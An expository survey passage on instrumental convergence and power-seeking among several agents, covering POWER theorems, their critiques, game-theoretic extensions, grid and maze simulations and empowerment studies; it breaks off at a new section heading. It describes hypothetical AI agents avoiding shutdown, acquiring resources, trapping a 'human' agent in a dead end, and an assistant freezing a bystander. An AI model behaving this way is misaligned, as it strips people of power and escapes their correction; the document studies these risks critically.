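# Convergent Instrumental Goals When Several Agents Share an Environment

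## Why agents with different goals would seek the same means

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to seek many of the same means, including survival, resources and power. These means are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, whether a person, a firm, a state or a machine. Computer scientists and philosophers developed the thesis to predict how very capable artificial agents might behave when nobody knows exactly what those agents want. It is now one of the main reasons people fear that such agents would take power away from humans.

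The thesis was developed mostly for a single agent acting on a world that does not plan against it. Most real agents live among others who can trade with them, retaliate, combine against them or learn their habits, and it is not obvious that the same means stay attractive under those conditions. The single-agent case provides a baseline for comparison.

### The informal argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced artificial systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that the robot has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm improves every later game. A careless change might alter its goal, so it also has reason to study its own workings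 first and to make that goal explicit. Economists write such a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The robot also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can spend everything it has on travel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. The robot has reason to preserve its utility function, since a future version that wants something else will not win chess games, and to avoid being switched off, since it could then play no chess at all. It also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which are useful for chess and for almost any other goal.

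The argument does not require a designer to build in greed or a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the point about being turned off, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligent agents would not necessarily all come to want agreeable things. He also doubted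 that "drive" was the right word. People have no drive to fill out a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly all their other goals.

Bostrom listed five categories of convergent goal, which an everyday example can illustrate. Suppose one woman wants to restore an old church organ and her neighbour wants to run a shelter for stray dogs. Each has reason to stay alive and well, because death or illness would interrupt the work (self-preservation). Each would refuse hypnosis that replaced the ambition with a love of sailing, because nobody would then be working on the organ or the shelter (goal-content integrity). Both gain from learning to plan and reason better (cognitive enhancement) and from better tools (technological perfection), and both can use money, floor space and other people's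 time (resource acquisition).

Whether an agent has reason to seek these means depends on its goal and its circumstances. Survival is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future and who will still be able to advance it then. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, so Bostrom thought preserving final goals was more fundamental than survival. Some agents also have little use for more intelligence. An agent with reliable advisers may not need it, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanized looms. In contrast, when resources are very easy to acquire, even a modest goal can justify acquiring a great many. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count. Bostrom found the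 case for perfect consistency less convincing than Omohundro did, since an agent loses little by keeping incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone able to exploit them. Both writers also allowed exceptions where other agents can see an agent's goals and respond to them.

The thesis also does not make an agent's behavior easy to predict. We may know that the organ restorer will look for money without knowing where she will look.

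### Measuring power

Most of the items on Bostrom's list are forms of power in the ordinary sense, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The informal argument does not specify how much power an agent would want or in which environments, and sceptics could reply that the worry projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

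The analysis uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns each state a numerical reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it follows the best policy for R.

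That number measures how well an agent at s can serve one particular goal. Power concerns many goals, so Turner and colleagues averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

E_R is the average over an assumed distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being at s and has no control over it. The remaining sum begins with γ times the next step's reward, so dividing by γ gives that reward full weight. The weights are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average. This puts POWER on the same scale as a single reward. It is the reward per step that an agent can get from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

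Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Each cell's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a very impatient agent, with γ close to 0, only the next step counts. It can choose among five cells from the centre and three from a corner. The expected highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1), so POWER is 5/6, about 0.83, at the centre and 3/4 at the corner. For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, the starting cell hardly matters, because the agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there. POWER then approaches 9/10 everywhere. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. The centre and the corner are two steps apart, so at γ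 = 0.99 their POWER differs by at most 0.02.

The result is different for irreversible moves. If we add a tenth state, "off", which the agent can enter from the grid but never leave, POWER there is 1/2 at every discount factor. The agent has no choices left, so its POWER is just the average of one random number.

### What the theorems establish

POWER ranks states but doesn't show which actions agents would take, so Turner and colleagues also asked how often an action is optimal across reward functions. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they had to define what it means for an action to be optimal for "most" of them. They took any reward function, shuffled which state gets which reward, and counted the shuffled versions for which the action is optimal.

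The grid with the off state shows how the voting works. If the ten states have ten different rewards and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (the case γ = 1), it will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Whatever the ten rewards are, exactly one in ten of the ways to shuffle them among the states puts the highest on "off", so the agent avoids shutdown in the other nine-tenths.

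The general results need a symmetry in the environment. Each policy an agent could follow from a given state produces a visit pattern, which is the discounted number of times the agent would visit every state. One state's options contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second state's set of patterns into part of the first's. (The second set can leave out patterns that are not the single best choice for any reward function.) If so, at any discount factor, at least as many shufflings give the first state strictly higher POWER than the second as give it strictly lower POWER.

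A related result applies to actions. Suppose that the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action b, and that the agent can get into either region only by choosing a or b now. Then a is optimal under at least as many shufflings as b, because swapping the labels of b's options with those of their copies turns each reward function that favours b into a different one that favours a.

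Exact copies of this sort are rare. For agents that maximize long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues relax the requirement and compare only the endings, meaning the states or cycles in which an agent can end up, whatever the route. The larger set of endings must contain a copy of the smaller, and the two together must share no states with the other endings that could be strictly best. Under these conditions, such agents tend to finish in the larger set. A terminal state is a single ending, so they tend to avoid it when several others are available. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings within reach. If the usual score is replaced with any other assignment of rewards, most ways of shuffling those rewards among the states still favour staying alive.

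The paper gives a counterexample which shows that the tendency of optimal actions to lead to more power is not true by definition. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet when rewards are uniformly random, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time. The state with more POWER also gives access to the other state's endings, but for most goals the extra power is of no use and going there is a detour.

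### From useful to pursued

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems cover only finite, fully observed environments and agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner later raised a more basic concern in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained system need not aim at reward at all. If he is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that training is likely to produce.

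David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he is lucky to be honest, or that people with roughly his upbringing are equally likely to turn out either way. He also shows that the theorem's result depends heavily on how the states are drawn. Suppose the single off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours entering it. One can answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then a count of states was never good evidence about shutdown. His objection seems right as far as counting goes,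 and it is a reason not to read the nine-tenths in the grid example as a probability for real machines.

More broadly, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement does not show that an agent will pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals, since agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that an agent keen to preserve its options might even lose some by disempowering people, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

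Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent without using reward functions or counting states. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes, and it maximizes expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its options at a given point are the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about from there. Tarsney models ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. If one path offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to take the first path than the second. Survival roughly meets this condition, on the idealized assumption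 that a living agent could get whatever its death would bring about simply by doing nothing. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Dreamland does not undermine this result, because an agent that can enter it at any time keeps every option by staying out for now.

Few choices have this shape. Most actions open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no ranking of all situations by power can predict in every case which of two a random agent is likelier to choose. His proof applies whenever there are three or more outcomes. With four, for example, one path might let the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and then draw evenly among the other three, while another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, expects 1 from the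 first path, where it rules out the bad outcome, and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the others, expects 1/3 from the first path and 1/2 from the second. Which path confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, although the thesis was meant to avoid that dependence.

The difficulty fades as power becomes nearly absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every option, so no other position can give any agent higher expected utility, and power that comes close to it is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to it and pursuing power is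 risky and rules out a quiet life.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their titles suggest. Tarsney grants that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, but thinks that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy it, so agents would still tend to seek power on balance. Thorstad denies that we know so little, since people select and train these systems for particular purposes. They differ mainly on how closely an unfamiliar agent's goals resemble a random draw, which theorems about random draws cannot settle.

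### The assumption of a passive world

All of these results leave out other agents or treat them as part of the environment. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This can describe the ghosts in Pac-Man, which move by fixed rules, but not a human opponent who has watched the player's last hundred games and changed tactics accordingly. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Bostrom warned that the presence of rivals of similar power might qualify his examples in important ways that nobody yet fully understood.

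One agent can have power over outcomes without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person can get his topping only if the others cannot prevent it.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. A strategy is an agent's full plan of action. A best response is the strategy that does best for an agent, given what the others do. Suppose the organ restorer and her neighbour share a van. Having it on Saturday is worth 2 to either of them and having it on Sunday is worth 1, but if they book the same day, they quarrel and both get 0. If she books Saturday, his best response is to book Sunday.

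A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium she chooses Saturday and he chooses Sunday, and in another they choose the reverse. She has no optimal policy of the kind the theorems describe until she knows or can influence what he will do.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum. Two heirs dividing a fixed legacy are playing a constant-sum game, since each extra euro for one is a euro less for the other, and no agreement could make both better off. The van example is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both neighbours want the Saturday, but they also want to avoid a clash, since their payoffs add up to 3 if they choose different days and to 0 if they choose the same one. Each loses something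 if they fail to reach an agreement.

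## Measuring one agent's power when another agent is present

POWER is the average reward an agent would get by following the best policy for each goal it might have, so the organ restorer can't calculate hers until she knows what her neighbour will do with the van. In a project that Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos extended the measure to games by taking the other players' strategies as given.

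### Power given what the others do

The extension uses Bayesian games, in which players may be unsure of one another's goals. Chance first assigns each player a type, which settles how that player values every outcome. All the players know how likely each combination of types is. They then choose their actions independently. A strategy states, for each type a player might have, how likely the player is to take each action. Let σ stand for everybody's strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everybody's except player i's. Then f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) is the payoff that player i can expect from action a_i when its type is t_i, and its POWER is

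POWER(i, σ) = E_{t_i} [ max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) ]

For each goal the player might have, the formula takes the reward from the player's best action against the others' strategies. It then averages these rewards over all the goals.

Suppose that having the van is worth 2 to the organ restorer on one day of the weekend and 1 on the other, and that the better day is equally likely to be Saturday or Sunday. If her neighbour always books Saturday, she can always have Sunday, which is worth 2 to her half the time and 1 the other half, so her POWER is 1.5. If he tosses a coin, she does best to book her better day, which she gets half the time, and her POWER falls to 1. If he gives up the van altogether, her POWER rises to 2. Her skills and possessions are the same in all three cases. The strategy she actually follows does not enter the formula either, because POWER measures what she could get.

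Turner first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. That would treat the neighbour as an enemy who tries to book whichever day she wants, even if he has no wish to annoy her. Turner and Stavrianos settled on a definition that avoids this, but it requires forecasting what the other players will actually do, which may be the hardest thing to know.

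### The total in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game with constant c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, whatever strategies they follow. It adds up to exactly c only if those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best action yields at least as much as the mix of actions it actually uses, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Each player's POWER is therefore at least its actual expected payoff. These payoffs add up to c, so total POWER is at least c. The two are equal only if no player could do better for any goal it might have, given what the others do, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game. Otherwise, total POWER exceeds c by the total expected payoff that players lose by not playing best responses.

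Matching pennies is a simple case. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1, and if they differ, the reverse happens. The constant is 0, and each player has only one possible goal, so POWER doesn't need to be averaged over goals. At the game's equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can then expect more than 0 from any action, so each has a POWER of 0. If only the first player changes strategy, showing heads 80% of the time, the second could show tails every time and expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The first player's POWER is still 0, because its opponent's strategy hasn't changed, so the two POWER values sum to 0.6. If both show heads 80% of the time, each could expect 0.6, the first player by always showing heads and the second by always showing tails, and the sum is 1.2. With these strategies,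 the coins actually match 68% of the time, so the first player averages 0.36 a round and the second −0.36, and their payoffs still add up to 0.

Chess between two beginners is similar. Only one of them can win, but a perfect player who took over either side would easily beat the other, so both have the power to win. As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes to exploit, and at equilibrium they have only a fixed total of power to share. Stavrianos drew from this a general principle of power scarcity, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense.

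The theorem supports this principle only partly. It fixes the total at equilibrium, but better play by one player can still raise the total. Suppose again that the first player shows heads 80% of the time, and that the second, who had been mixing evenly, notices and switches to tails every time. The second player is now playing better, and its POWER stays at 0.6. But the first player could now win every round by showing tails, so its POWER rises from 0 to 1 and the total rises from 0.6 to 1.6. The theorem also does not describe a struggle for POWER within a single two-player game. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same payoff at every equilibrium, so at equilibrium neither has any POWER to gain. Scarcity appears when we compare different positions. If both players play perfectly, a change in position that improves one's prospects must worsen the other's by the same amount.

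When the essay appeared on a forum for alignment research, a reader objected that it formalized an obvious point, that playing a zero-sum game better leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had wrongly expected POWER to add up to the same constant whatever the players did, and had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. The reader reread the theorem, admitted that he had at first missed why the total can exceed the constant, and became a little more interested in the approach. Another reader disliked the result itself, since it implies that players have the most power between them when they all play badly, and proposed counting only each player's share of the total. Turner thought this would hide the fact that bad play leaves more for others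 to take. The first reader's objection seems fair to the general claim that power is scarce among competent rivals, which few people would have doubted, but less fair to the theorem, because most people would not guess the sums of 0.6 and 1.2 in matching pennies.

### When the players want the same thing

Players' interests conflict completely in constant-sum games. At the other extreme, all players receive identical payoffs. Stavrianos suspected but did not prove that the sum of the players' POWER in these identical-payoff games equals the sum of the best each player could get if all the others did exactly what that player wanted.

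Agents with identical payoffs have no reason to fight over POWER, but they may still have less of it than they could. Suppose two friends must each choose a café without being able to phone each other. Meeting at the good café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the bad one is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If both habitually go to the bad café, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1. The sum is then 2, and it reaches its maximum of 4 only if both already go to the good café.

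Most games lie between these two extremes. Later work in the same project scored a game by comparing the highest total the players can reach together with the total they would have if each got its own favourite outcome, even if those outcomes conflict. The two totals are equal for the friends (4 and 4), differ by 1 for the neighbours who both prefer the van on Saturday (3 and 4), and differ by 2 in matching pennies (0 and 2). That work did not establish how such a score relates to the scarcity of POWER, so power scarcity remains a conjecture for these intermediate games.

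A shared goal also does not guarantee that power is spread evenly. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and Dennis, points out that training a team of agents only on task performance can make the team so dependent on one member that its failure or ill will would ruin the result. POWER does not capture this risk because it measures how well an agent can do for itself, not how much damage it could do to the others. Li and Dennis argue for training teams explicitly to avoid such concentrations of power.

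### An AI agent that learns after the human agent

Matching pennies lasts one move, but most fears about power-seeking concern long sequences of moves. One might extend POWER to these by assuming that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, but a game often has more than one. When both neighbours prefer Saturday, the organ restorer's POWER is 2 in the equilibrium where she gets Saturday and 1 in the equilibrium where her neighbour does. In a third equilibrium, each books Saturday two-thirds of the time and her POWER is 2/3.

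In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and simonsdsuo (a username) avoided the choice by making the agents learn in turn. In simulations on small grids, a "human" agent first learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions while an "AI" agent moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human agent's policies, gave the AI agent its own random reward functions, and let it learn the best policy against each frozen one. This order represents the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed to it. Finally, the experimenters computed how much reward each agent could expect from every state, averaged over both agents' goals.

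POWER measures slightly different things for the two agents. The AI agent's POWER is the reward it can collect by responding optimally to what the human agent does, as in Stavrianos's definition. The human agent's POWER is the reward it collects by following a policy it learned before the AI agent had any goals.

A state in these experiments is a pair of positions, one for each agent. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so a three-by-three grid has 81 states. Each agent has its own random reward, between 0 and 1, for every state. β is the correlation between the two agents' rewards, and α is the correlation between their POWER across the states. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means that they show neither tendency.

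With identical rewards (β = 1), the agents had identical POWER (α = 1) because both always collected the same reward at the same time. The human agent benefited slightly more from the AI agent's freedom of movement than from its own. Its POWER was 0.914 when it stood in the centre with the AI agent in a corner, and 0.921 when they changed places. With unrelated rewards (β = 0), the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. The human agent now had most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner, and it lost POWER wherever the AI agent had more options. Although the agents' final goals were unrelated, positions that were instrumentally useful to one tended to be bad for the other, which Harris and his co-author called instrumental misalignment by default.

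The conflict on this grid was mostly one-sided. The AI agent's freedom could reduce the human agent's POWER. The AI agent had more POWER in the centre than in a corner, but the human agent's position made almost no difference to the AI agent's POWER, so the AI agent had almost nothing to gain from the human agent's confinement.

### Where the conflict comes from

The reason is easiest to see on a grid where each agent cares only about the next step and can either stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. The AI agent knows the human agent's policy, so it knows where the human agent will be next and can pick the best reward within reach. Its POWER is therefore the same as for an agent alone on the grid, 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the centre.

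The AI agent's moves are effectively random to the human agent because their goals are unrelated. The value of each of the human agent's options is therefore an average over the cells the AI agent might move to, three if the AI agent is in a corner and five if it is in the centre. An average of more random numbers tends to lie closer to 1/2, so the options differ less and the best of them is worth less. If the human agent is in the centre, its POWER is about 0.69 when the AI agent is in a corner and about 0.65 when the AI agent is also in the centre. Over all 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.6. Neither agent has done anything to hinder the other, and the AI agent's freedom of movement reduces the human agent's POWER only by making the world harder to predict.

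The result also depends on how the experimenters sampled the goals. Because every pair of positions had its own reward, each step by the AI agent gave the human agent an entirely new set of rewards. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, and they could still pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been exactly 0. So this version of misalignment by default applies to agents whose goals concern the whole state of the world, including each other's positions. That may be a reasonable description of people, who care about many things that a powerful machine could alter, but it is a poor description of two programs that each manage a separate warehouse.

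The experimenters also asked how similar the agents' goals must be before the conflict disappears. They found that β had to reach about 0.2 before α rose to 0, and concluded that avoiding the conflict takes a real effort at alignment. The figure depends on how they produced the intermediate cases. To get β = 0.2, they gave the two agents identical reward functions in 20% of draws and unrelated ones in the other 80%, which is different from giving them goals that always overlap a little. With this method, the POWER of each state is a weighted average of its values at β = 0 and β = 1, and the experimenters noted that another method could give a different curve. They also warned that a correlation is a crude measure of how well goals agree. Even if two agents agree about nearly everything, the AI agent's favourite outcomes might be the human agent's worst, and a capable AI agent would pursue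 them.

### A maze with a dead end

The grid was small and open, so Harris and simonsdsuo next used a maze with 31 open cells, again with unrelated goals. They compared short-sighted agents (discount factor γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They also compared the original rule, under which the agents could pass through each other, with a rule that forbade them to occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows.

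| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a cell, the short-sighted ones behaved much as they had on the open grid. In one position, the human agent had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI agent stood beside it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction, which had more exits. When the agents were more patient, the correlation weakened to −0.32, probably because a patient agent can leave a poor starting cell, so the number of exits from that cell matters less to either agent.

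Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Two agents standing side by side now blocked each other, which lowered both agents' POWER and gave them a common interest in keeping apart. This effect was large enough to reverse which of the AI agent's two positions left the human agent with more POWER. The human agent now had a POWER of 0.640 with the AI agent next to it in the corridor, and 0.651 with the AI agent at the junction.

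For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse, because the maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. When the human agent was inside and the AI agent was close enough to reach the exit first, the human agent's POWER was low and the AI agent's reached its maximum. The AI agent's rewards depended on where both agents stood, so keeping the human agent in one place presumably gave it more control over what it cared about. On the open grid, by contrast, the AI agent had been nearly indifferent to the human agent's position. The maze result is much closer to what people fear from power-seeking machines, and it required only a narrow passage and sufficiently far-sighted agents that could not pass through each other. The experimenters reported, without publishing the data, that the advantage of blocking appeared rather abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

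The two figures of −0.45 therefore have different causes. The short-sighted agents had acquired a shared interest, whereas one of the far-sighted agents could imprison the other. A single correlation cannot distinguish these cases. It can also fail to reveal rivalry at all. For example, two friends playing the building game Minecraft together may value nearly every state of the game alike, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

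In the first post of the series, Harris called the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", at least in the settings studied. The design doesn't support a claim that strong, because the agents were maximizing their rewards and the experimenters worked out afterwards which states had been useful to them. The simulations show that a position can benefit one agent at another's expense, which is a premise of the thesis. They don't show whether agents trained in some other way would seek such positions.

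The setting also favors the AI agent, which knows the human agent's policy completely and has all the time it needs to find the best reply. The human agent never learns that the AI agent has goals, and it enters the dead end as readily on the last visit as on the first. A person who had been trapped there would stay out or bring someone to keep the exit clear. The experimenters accepted that their model fits the limiting case of an overwhelmingly superior AI much better than the period before it, and that it is of little use for analyzing chess between roughly equal players. The model also leaves out mutual uncertainty. Two agents with the same goal but no view of each other's workings might each guard their own survival to make sure the goal is achieved, and end up competing for resources. This cannot happen in the model, because identical rewards always give identical POWER.

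Some of the results may also depend on details of the setup. In early tests, the AI agent's movements while the human agent was still learning made a considerable difference. A human agent that had practised against fixed movements was easier to exploit later than one that had practised against random ones. Harris and simonsdsuo said their conclusions rested on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study, and that they had room to report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They thought misalignment by default was fairly robust, but added that it would be good news if they were wrong.

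### Empowerment as another measure

POWER requires an assumption about which goals an agent might have, but researchers in robotics and artificial life use a measure that does not. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) starts from the idea that it is generally good to be prepared, and describes a way to measure how prepared an agent is. The paper gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how it might improve their lives.

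An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that its actions can carry into what it later observes. Formally, it is the maximum of I(A; S) over all the ways the agent might choose its actions A, where S is what its sensors register some steps later and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four results it can tell apart, its empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers can identify one of four results. If a locked door makes all four actions end the same way, its empowerment is 0. Noise lowers empowerment, and so do poor sensors, because an effect that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Salge and colleagues equate vanished empowerment with the agent's death, so an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid dying without being told to.

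Like POWER, empowerment is higher when an agent has more options open, and another agent can reduce it in much the same way as on the open grid, by making the results of one's actions harder to foresee. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. An agent's empowerment is the amount of signal that gets through once every agent has settled on a best response to the interference from the rest. This removes one limitation of the maze experiments, because no agent has to come first or be superior.

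How agents interact depends heavily on their relative strength. When Shah and colleagues coupled two simulated pendulums with a tendon and had each maximize only its own empowerment, a strong and a weak agent formed a hierarchy in which one dominated, while two agents of comparable strength cooperated. The outcome also depends on what agents can perceive. In a simulated flock of 125, agents that maximized their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work, simulated animals with a closely related goal, keeping as many different future views open as possible, flocked together in one direction. So trying to keep options open does not by itself determine whether agents will come into conflict.

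### Helping one person at another's expense

The agents discussed so far pursued their own goals, but an assistant with no goals of its own can also shift power from one person to another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates three agents on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that works for the user. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere each time they are reached, and boxes can block their way.

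The researchers trained the assistant in two ways. One version maximized the user's empowerment, which they estimated from how much the user's next action affected where the user would be three steps later. This approach has some appeal for designers because the assistant can be useful without guessing what the user wants. The other version inferred the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it. Neither kind of training took the bystander's empowerment into account. The researchers measured it afterwards, and the trained assistant had disempowered the bystander if the bystander's empowerment was lower than it was beside an assistant that acted at random.

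They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and tested both kinds of assistant on them. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
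| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two rows show no significant difference between the two kinds of assistant. In the last two the difference is large, and since the layouts were the same, it must come from what the assistant was trying to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as a nuisance, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant had less reason to do this, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. They also suggest that this other assistant did less harm when it could move any box because it had more ways to help the user, and fewer of them got in the bystander's way.

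The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another rearranged boxes from along the sides to form a narrow gap and stayed in it. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. In another layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never had any reason to go there.

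This last case shows how much the result depends on the comparison. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the trained one counts as having disempowered the bystander by leaving the box alone. With no assistant at all, the bystander would have been just as stuck, so by that comparison the trained assistant did it no harm. The percentages also depend on how the program generated the layouts. It placed the user where boxes could trap it, with the trapping boxes beside it, so that the assistant would have something to do. The table is good evidence that the effect is common on small, crowded grids and varies with the assistant's objective, but it doesn't show how often an assistant in an office would have the same effect.

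The paper also includes a theorem about when such harm occurs. It concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, both now and later. If the trained assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's losses from them exceed its gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than it would have beside the reference assistant. The conclusion nearly restates the assumptions, but it draws attention to the assistant's behavior as well as the layout of the room, since a narrow passage does no harm unless an agent has a reason to stand in it.

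One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in 106 of which the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person. An assistant in a building full of people would also need to know what each of them could do.

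As in the maze, the person who loses out cannot respond. The user and the bystander both follow fixed route-planning rules, so the bystander will keep approaching the user even if the assistant freezes it every time. It cannot learn to take another route, complain to the user, or offer to stay out of the user's way in exchange for a clear path of its own.

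## Trading with other agents or taking from them

Other agents own much of what an agent might want, so an agent that seeks resources often has to choose between trading for them and taking them. If the neighbour has the van on the day the organ restorer needs it, for example, she can pay him for it, offer to walk his dogs, or take the keys while he is asleep. Some writers have expected intelligent machines to trade. J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful machines would behave ethically in order to profit from trade, and Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that shows which conditions this expectation depends on.

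### A model of an agent that can take what it needs

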